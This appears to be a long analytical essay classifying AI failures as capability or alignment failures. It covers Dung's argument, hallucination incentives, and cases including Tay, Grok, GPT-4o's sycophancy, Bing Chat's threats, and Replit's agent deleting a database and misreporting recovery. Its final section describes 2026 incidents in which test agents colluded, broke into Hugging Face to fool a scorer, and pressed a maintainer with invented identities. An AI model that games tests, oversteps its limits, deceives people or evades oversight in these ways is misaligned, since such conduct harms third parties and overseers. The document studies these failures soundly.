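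3. A changed prompt brings out the right behaviour. The language model GPT-3 did better at reasoning and mathematics when its instructions included a phrase about thinking step by step. Dung infers that it had the knowledge all along and was not trying to use it.

Comparing the difficulty of tasks is risky because it relies on what people find easy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. By human standards, counting the one D is easier than writing a fluent essay, which the same model can do. But language models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. DeepSeek-V3's error therefore looks like a lack of skill, although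 it fits Dung's description of an alignment failure.

The comparison with weaker systems is better evidence, though both of Dung's examples are conjectures about what a weaker system would do. The comparison can also mislead. Children who used to say "went" often start saying "goed" once they learn the rule for past tenses. They know more and make a new mistake, but they are still trying to speak correctly.

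Success with a new prompt can show that a system already had an ability, but not why it failed to use it before. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. He still has the ability there, and he may be trying as hard as ever. They treat the prompt as a test condition, like the lighting. Asking for step-by-step work may help a model as pencil and paper help a person with long division, so the earlier failure need not mean that the model was pursuing a different goal.

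Success is not always evidence of ability, either. In another of their examples, someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. It gives the right answer without doing the addition. To use Dung's test properly, a researcher has to check that the new prompt did not supply the answer and that the model succeeds reliably across many similar questions.

### Are a chatbot's false statements alignment failures?

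Dung counts hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that language models produce, as alignment failures. In January 2023, for example, ChatGPT would insist that 47 is larger than 64, though OpenAI had trained it to be honest. Dung describes the model's goal as a blend of predicting text and pleasing the people who rate its answers. He argues that OpenAI wanted helpful, honest and harmless answers and that the ratings were only a means to get them. This is his reply to the possible objection that pleasing raters is exactly what OpenAI trained the model to do.

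Research on hallucination suggests that a failure does not always fit a single category. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model failed both by not knowing the date and by answering anyway.

Not knowing the date is a capability failure, and giving the model better goals would not supply the date. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learnt. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen with a method from Alan Turing. He used the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained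 should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors, provided the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text.

Guessing instead of admitting ignorance is harder to classify. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model that it will lose points for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the model is more than 90% sure.

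*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) compares the result of such incentives to reward hacking. Human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, so training on their feedback can reward a model for sounding sure. Knowing when to say "I don't know" takes skill, and models seem to have some of it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. If a model can tell that it is guessing but presents the guess as fact because training rewarded it for doing so, the failure is at least partly one of alignment.

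Researchers also disagree about whether more capability would remove hallucinations. Some have argued, based on the limits of computation, that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. Kalai and colleagues object that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions, using a calculator for arithmetic, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be very useful, since it would leave most questions unanswered.

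Dung grants in a note that alignment and capability cannot always be separated cleanly. A model that generalises poorly from its raters' feedback may fall back on merely predicting text. He would still call this an alignment failure in some sense, because the designers never aimed for text prediction, but a more capable model might not fail this way. One premise of the growth argument is that greater capability does not by itself correct a wrong goal, but on Dung's account it sometimes could.

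### From present systems to more capable ones

Dung draws five features of misalignment from the boat and the chatbots, and reasons from them to more capable systems:

| Feature | Evidence from the two cases | What Dung expects of more capable systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to predict, and sometimes hard to detect | OpenAI did not foresee the lagoon, and ChatGPT seems reliable in casual use | Harder still, as people struggle to judge the systems' work |
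| Hard to remedy | False and offensive answers survived training meant to prevent them | Perhaps impossible to remedy, if a system resists |
| Not tied to one training method | The boat learned from rewards, GPT-3 from text, and ChatGPT from text and human feedback | Misalignment could arise in them too, however people train them |
| Makes a system less useful | Unreliable answers limit what people can do with ChatGPT | Developers have some reason not to release a misaligned system |
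| The default result of machine learning | Designers needed much trial and error to get the goals they wanted | Trial and error may be too dangerous |

Dung's most persuasive point is that if a system writes scientific papers that no reviewer can fully follow, people may be unable to tell whether it is advancing knowledge or making things up. Training on human feedback has a similar weakness, because raters reward what they believe is correct. A system with enough influence over what people read might earn approval by giving its raters false beliefs and then repeating them. Dung also expects better systems to find more ways to exploit a flawed reward.

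When designers discover a mistake in a current system, they adjust the training and try again. Dung thinks the same kind of mistake could be permanent in a very capable system, because the system might hide its goals or resist correction.

He gives two reasons why the risk might fall instead. First, misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so developers have a reason not to release them. Few people, for example, would buy a self-driving car that placed too little value on its passengers' safety. Second, more capable systems may generalise better from human feedback, which would make some alignment methods more effective.

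The commercial reason is weakest for deceptive systems, where people most need it. Buyers can reject a car that drives dangerously, but a system that successfully pretends to share its makers' goals would seem extremely useful. Dung makes this point himself, and adds that commercial and military competition would push people to use such systems. The improvement in generalisation may matter more. If it outpaces the growth in reward hacking, later systems would turn out better than the failures of 2023 suggest. Only measurements over successive generations of models can show which effect is larger.

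Dung's claim that misalignment is the default does not follow from his cases. He chose both because something had gone wrong. He would need to know how often training goes right to show that failure is the usual result. He acknowledges that two cases cannot cover the subject. The cases support the weaker conclusion that a system can be skilled and still pursue the wrong thing, and that its designers may not foresee this.

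### Systems that do not work

Many failures of deployed AI are unlike the boat's. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many AI products don't work, and that talk of ethics and values distracts from this. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which failing technology caused harm. They sort the failures into impossible tasks, bad engineering, problems that appear after release, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

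These failures did serious harm. A system in Michigan falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, voice-recognition software marked 97% of English-language tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas even though it could not check the results. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors. ScaleFactor sold accounting software, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

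Raji and colleagues call the fear of losing control of an AI "extremely premature". The fear is of an AI that is dangerous because it works too well, and they say it presupposes an industry able to make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing the objective. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted their list of failures and treated malfunctioning products as a risk in their own right.

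They are right that better values would not have repaired Idaho's records. They also make a good case for testing products before release, which doesn't depend on the paperclip argument. But their description of the fear fits only the version in which designers choose a bad goal. In Yudkowsky's version, designers choose a good goal and training produces something else. That is a danger because the industry cannot make AI carry out whatever objective developers choose.

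Some of Raji and colleagues' cases also resemble the boat, because the designers gave the system a goal that was easier to measure than the one they wanted. Predictive policing tools are supposed to forecast crime, but nobody has complete data on crime, so developers use police records, which partly reflect where the police choose to look. Raji and colleagues classify this as an impossible task, but it could equally be called a badly chosen objective.

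Raji and colleagues' evidence gives some support to the people they criticise, because it casts doubt on LeCun's confidence in engineers' safeguards. They describe companies that released products without adequate tests, and public bodies that relied on results they could not check. If developers are as careless with more capable systems, we should be less confident that they will notice a wrong goal in time. The paper also came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, when it was much easier to say that AI systems did not work well enough to be dangerous than it has been since agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

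### Will the next design fail in the same way?

A critic could accept Dung's reading of the boat and still doubt that it applies to systems built on another design. Some failures do disappear with the design that caused them. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" to go on in choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time if this sentence and the same sentence with "He" are equally common. Later models can use much more of the preceding text, so this failure did not show that language models would always confuse "his" and "her".

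By contrast, the analysis of guessing by Kalai and colleagues does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, whether a student or a language model takes it. The boat's problem also came from its reward, and a different network trained on the same score could have learnt to circle too. A failure is therefore more likely to carry over to a future system if it comes from what people reward than from a limit of one design.

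Developers can change what they reward. In 2016 OpenAI suggested that systems might learn from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from playing many similar games, which would teach them the usual goal of a racing game. Developers of language models now routinely use demonstrations and feedback, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can bring back the boat's problem of earning reward without doing the intended task. Dung expects misalignment to be possible in any system with goals, but his cases all come from machine learning with neural networks, and he leaves other designs to future research.

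### An example in probabilities

How much a present failure should change someone's mind about later systems depends on how much more likely the failure would be if those systems were going to have wrong goals than if they were not.

Suppose somebody starts with a 20% probability that capable systems will have wrong goals. In 100 equally likely futures, capable systems would have wrong goals in 20 and acceptable goals in 80. Researchers then observe a failure that would occur in 60% of the futures with wrong goals (12 of 20) and 30% of those with acceptable goals (24 of 80). Of the 36 futures with the failure, 12 have wrong goals, so the probability rises to 12/36, or 33%.

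If the failure would occur in half of each group, people would see it in 10 of the 20 futures and 40 of the 80. The probability is then 10/50, which is still 20%. A failure that is equally likely in both groups is therefore no evidence about the goals of later systems, even if it is embarrassing, expensive and very common.

A plain capability failure in an early AI system is usually poor evidence about whether its successors will have good goals. The early system will probably miscount letters or lose track of a long task either way, so neither sceptics nor people who worry about alignment can use such blunders to support their case. One exception is a persistent failure to understand what people want, which may make it harder for designers to give a system the goal of doing what they want.

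Capability failures are better evidence about when a dangerous system will arrive than about what goals it will have. Suppose the same person gives a 40% probability to dangerous capability arriving within ten years, then learns that current systems fail at long tasks. If this failure is half as likely when dangerous capability is within ten years as when it is further off, the 40% falls to 25%. With the probability of wrong goals still at 20%, the chance of a dangerous system with wrong goals within ten years falls from 8% to 5%. The failures are a reason for less alarm about the next decade, but not for expecting the system to have better goals when it arrives. Extra time might improve those goals if people use it to learn how to set them.

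By the same reasoning, anyone who counts an alignment failure as evidence that a future system will have wrong goals must also count the absence of failure as evidence that it won't. In the example where the chance of failure is 60% with wrong goals and 30% without them, no failure would occur in 8 of the 20 futures with wrong goals and in 56 of the other 80. Seeing no failure would therefore lower the probability of wrong goals from 20% to 8/64, or 12.5%.

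It also matters how many systems people examined before they found a failure. Suppose training goes wrong, as it did with the boat, in 10% of games if later systems will have wrong goals and in 5% if they will not. A failure in a single game chosen in advance then raises the 20% to 33%. But if researchers try 50 games, with independent results, and report only that at least one went wrong, such a report has a 99.5% chance in the first case and about a 92% chance in the second, so it raises the 20% only to about 21%. To learn more, a reader would have to know how many of the 50 games went wrong.

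## Public failures of chatbots and assistants

Most people know of AI's failures from a few news stories. In each of the six cases below, the maker gave some account of what went wrong, so we can ask what kind of failure it was. These accounts call for some caution, because a company would rather admit to a fault it can fix quickly than to one it doesn't understand.

### Pranks and jokes

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman to amuse people on Twitter. Within hours it was posting racist messages. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), Microsoft discovered that anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay could get it to post whatever came with the request. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, called the failure to foresee this attack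 a critical oversight. Engineers censored Tay's racist and sexist remarks, and it returned on 30 March. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users but later produced offensive remarks of its own, so the "repeat after me" requests don't explain all of its offensive posts.

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon found one that recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and another that gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks to eat. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and that almost everything written about it was a joke. A company that makes geological software had republished one such joke on its website, and the system summarised it faithfully. The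 advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from users' posts, but they did not work immediately. On 12 June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) described the glue as a "persistent recommendation".

The search system was doing the task Google built it for, but did it badly because it could not tell a joke from advice. Tay's parroting also looks like a lack of understanding, although a more careful maker would have blocked it. These cases fit the clumsiness argument best.

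### Instructions that worked too well

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had accidentally restored some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

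xAI's staff then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. They traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Under these lines, xAI said, Grok matched the tone of extremist posts when it should have refused to answer them. The company deleted the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that a maker gives a chatbot before every conversation.

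On this account, Grok did roughly what its makers had told it to do, and they had not considered how it would then behave in a conversation among extremists. Gabriel's distinction between following instructions and following intentions fits the case well.

But xAI's account is probably incomplete. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote on 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. He said that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying network that the prompt is supposed to steer. If he was right, training was part of the cause. The Decoder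 called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and noted that outsiders know little about how the company trains Grok.

Giving the same three lines of instructions to another company's model would be one way to test how far the instructions were to blame. If that model's replies stayed civil in the same threads, the instructions alone could not explain what Grok did.

### Training on applause

The clearest alignment failure among the six, and the least dramatic, came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

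OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

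A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose somebody asks about a mediocre business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering reply wins whenever the main signal's share is below two-thirds, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good.

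OpenAI's tests did not reveal the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence because the new reward signal had encouraged much the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

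By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The improvement under the new prompt matters for classifying the case, because better behaviour under a changed prompt is one of Dung's three signs of an alignment failure. The updated model was capable of flattering less, but its training had made flattery the default.

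### Two cases that are hard to classify

Microsoft added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Evan Hubinger collected examples of its behaviour in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). The chatbot told a user who had published its rules that those rules were "more important than not harming you". When a user asked where the second Avatar film was showing, it insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user". It told one man that it loved him, and argued when he said he loved his wife.

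Microsoft gave two causes of the behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. In a second post with the same main title, the company announced its remedy, a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit kept most users from encountering the behaviour but did not change the model's training.

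Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, thought the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story from its training text. Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained it. He raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that this kind of behaviour is harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which was more capable than the model ChatGPT had launched with. In the comments on Hubinger's post, however, one reader argued that Microsoft had rushed and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reader cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before release.

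If Microsoft skipped a stage of training, Bing's behaviour is evidence about careless companies, but only weak evidence about whether the usual methods work on larger models. If Hubinger's hypothesis was right, the problem should have got worse in later models. The film conversation, like DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday, combines two failures. The chatbot did not know the year, and it accused the user of behaving badly.

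The other unclear case involves an agent, sold by Replit, that writes and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent deleted his production database, which held live records. It then told him that a rollback to an earlier state would not work, though Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

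Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to investigate what had happened. The Stack quotes him as saying the company had backups and customers could restore a whole project with one click. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the software.

The agent may have lost track of the freeze order during a long task, or it may still have had the order available but given more weight to finishing the job. Researchers could test this by recreating the situation and repeating the order just before the deletion. If the agent then stopped, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

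Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This account does not establish why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without any access to the causes of its behaviour. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

### What more capability would have changed

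| Case | Kind of failure | Reason | With a more skilful system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, March 2016 | Capability failure, with a missing safeguard | It repeated abuse on request | Probably better, as it might recognise the trick |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Unclear | Confusion, role-play and hasty training would all fit | Better if confusion was the cause, otherwise perhaps worse |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Capability failure | It summarised jokes as if they were advice | Better |
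| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Alignment failure | Training rewarded approval, and a new prompt reduced the flattery | Worse, as the flattery would be harder to notice |
| Grok, July 2025 | Bad instructions from the maker, perhaps also bad training | Experiments traced the posts to three lines | Worse, if it followed the same lines more persuasively |
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Unclear | It either lost track of the freeze or disregarded it | Better if it forgot, worse if it was hiding its mistakes |

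The last column concerns skill, not access. Giving these systems more access would have made every case worse. Bing Chat had no means of carrying out its threats, so they led to nothing more than screenshots. Replit's agent had permission to alter a live database, so what may have been an ordinary mistake destroyed somebody's records. Developers have been increasing both skill and access, so the cases where skill helps might reassure readers too much, since a system that makes fewer mistakes can still do more damage if it has much more access.

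GPT-4o is the case that most resembles the paperclip argument, although nothing suggests that it was a single-minded maximiser. As with the boat in CoastRunners, more skill would have made the model better at earning the wrong reward. Instead of calling every idea brilliant, a skilful flatterer finds the compliment that its user is ready to believe, and the user then reports being satisfied with the advice. The mistake was easy to correct because OpenAI had kept the previous version and the model did nothing to stop the company from restoring it.

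### How the two sides use these cases

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known argument from such failures in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard to train the chatbot not to give offensive or dangerous answers, but users got round the training, for example by asking how to start a car without its key in an encoding called base64. Alexander argued that this was a warning whether or not readers cared about stolen cars or rude chatbots, because one of the world's leading AI companies had tried its best methods and could not control its own product.

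He expected OpenAI to solve its publicity problem by training away each failure as users found it, but he worried about where that approach would lead. He cited an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve a story-writing model's failure rate. If every further 6,000 examples halved it again, 60,000 would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original level. That would be a great success for a chatbot, but not for a system whose first serious failure is a disaster. He argued that the method also fails if a system learns to behave well only while people are watching.

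His argument gives good reason to doubt that companies can install whatever behaviour they choose. It is weaker evidence that AI systems have dangerous goals of their own, because in most of the examples a person was trying hard to get a forbidden answer, and a tool is not misaligned just because a determined person can misuse it. One of Alexander's examples bears more directly on goals. If a user asked ChatGPT to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, it would explain why its own behaviour was wrong and then carry on with it. This seems to illustrate, on a small scale, Bensinger's point that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too, though the chatbot may only have been playing the part it was given.

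The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a later version of the argument in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes a 2023 statement by two leading OpenAI researchers that current alignment techniques depend on people being able to supervise AI, and that people will not reliably be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. In the flattery case, supervision failed even on ordinary tasks, because the users who pressed thumbs-up were the supervisors and they approved of answers that were bad for them.

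Hubinger's claim was more specific than Alexander's. Bing Chat often seemed to turn hostile without anyone trying to provoke it, and Hubinger thought its hostility was worse than anything he had seen people coax out of ChatGPT. Under the narrow definition, "misaligned" fairly describes a search assistant that threatens people, if it was capable of acting otherwise. This doesn't show that the chatbot had a goal outside the conversation, and Karnofsky's explanation suggests that it did not.

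Sceptics looked at the same conversations and saw a faulty product. A commenter on Hubinger's post predicted that people would disagree about whether such an event was a warning shot or an "easily patched minor bug". A warning shot by definition does no serious damage, so the event itself cannot settle the disagreement. In the forum discussion *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, one participant hoped that Bing would be a harmless lesson in what AI could do with more power. Another expected people to conclude that Microsoft had dealt with the problem and there was nothing to worry about.

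The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom the comments on Hubinger's post also quote, argued that most abilities develop slowly, so if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, they will see it coming and have plenty of time to stop it. His example was his children, aged five and three, who once tried to trick him at hide-and-seek while whispering loudly and giggling.

Ng may be right that clumsy deception will come before skilful deception. But his argument also depends on people acting on what they see, and the cases are discouraging. OpenAI released GPT-4o even though its testers had noticed that something was off about it. If the Wall Street Journal was right, Microsoft released Bing Chat after OpenAI had told it that the model needed more work. In both cases people noticed the early sign, but other considerations outweighed it.

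Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, agrees with the sceptics' description of these systems but does not find it reassuring. He argues that an unreliable system can be dangerous without being superintelligent, because people give it responsibilities it cannot handle. Lemkin made a similar complaint about Replit when he asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

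Marcus's argument is hard to dispute, but it supports a different kind of work than Alexander's does. Replit's separation of live and test databases protects customers whether the agent is forgetful or has the wrong goal, as long as the agent can't get round the barrier. Barriers are less dependable against a system that is good at getting past them, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

### What case reports leave out

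Bing Chat probably invented sources far more often than it threatened anyone, but people are more likely to share screenshots of threats. Some of the screenshots are also fake. In 2024 Google complained of a large number of fakes, including some that showed advice about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Hubinger could not be certain that all of his examples were genuine, though he thought their peculiar repetitiveness would have been hard for a person to imitate.

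Case reports also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Companies sometimes publish a rate, but it may measure something else. Google said that it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often the summaries were wrong. Even a low rate can produce many failures. If AI Overviews appeared on a billion different queries, one in seven million would be about 140 violations. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI answers were a thumbs-up, but this does not show how many of the other answers contained threats and how many contained outdated information.

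Failures that nobody reports are the hardest to count. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, wrote that versions of Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a complaint of this kind. Some of those versions used weaker models, which may have behaved better. They may also have misbehaved without anyone telling Microsoft.

Flattery is especially likely to go unnoticed because the people it harms tend to enjoy it. OpenAI discovered the problem within days partly because the change was sudden and users could compare the new version with the old. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month, users would have had no obvious moment to complain. Similarly, Lemkin learned that Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback only because he kept trying to recover his data. If he had believed the agent, newspapers would have reported a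 permanent loss, and nobody would have known that it had also given him false information.

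## Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Bing Chat could threaten people but could not act on its threats. In July 2026, after working together for days, agents running inside OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. Similar cases became public the same summer, most of them in tests of how well AI systems can hack.

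### What the OpenAI agents were doing

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said any other route would count as failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

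ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible because the weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 exercises, out of 898, that no model had solved, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed with one another. On those figures, an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

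On 8 July one agent concluded that its exercise was impossible and left a message asking for ideas in a software store it had noticed other agents using. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

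According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents had a cheat that could produce the flag for any exercise. They could have passed by submitting the flags. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool one. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

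Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Of the 100, 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 to get shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 to help other agents. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

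Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems.

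### How the investigators know

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The agents' chains of thought are better evidence of motive than the confession Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin, because they were written before the agents acted, not afterwards in answer to a question. The agents also wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. A chain of thought may still leave out some causes of a model's behaviour.

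The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less reliable than their count of messages.

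OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The only current explanation of how training contributed comes from OpenAI. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report wanted an outside body to have the same access and independence as American air-crash investigators.

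### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical. One agent dismissed the problem with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right that it had no malice.

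Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. A third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that proposed it accepted the veto, even though the group was breaking into computers at the time.

Few agents refused, however. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

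This was an alignment failure in the narrow sense, since the agents understood the limits of the task and broke them. It also meets one of Dung's tests, which is that changing the prompt leads to better behaviour. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The model was therefore able to attempt the exercises without breaking into other systems.

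### Other tests that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

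A similar incident occurred that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which described it in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

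These figures include a denominator, which most case reports lack, but they do not give a reliable rate. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When challenged publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without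 being told to.

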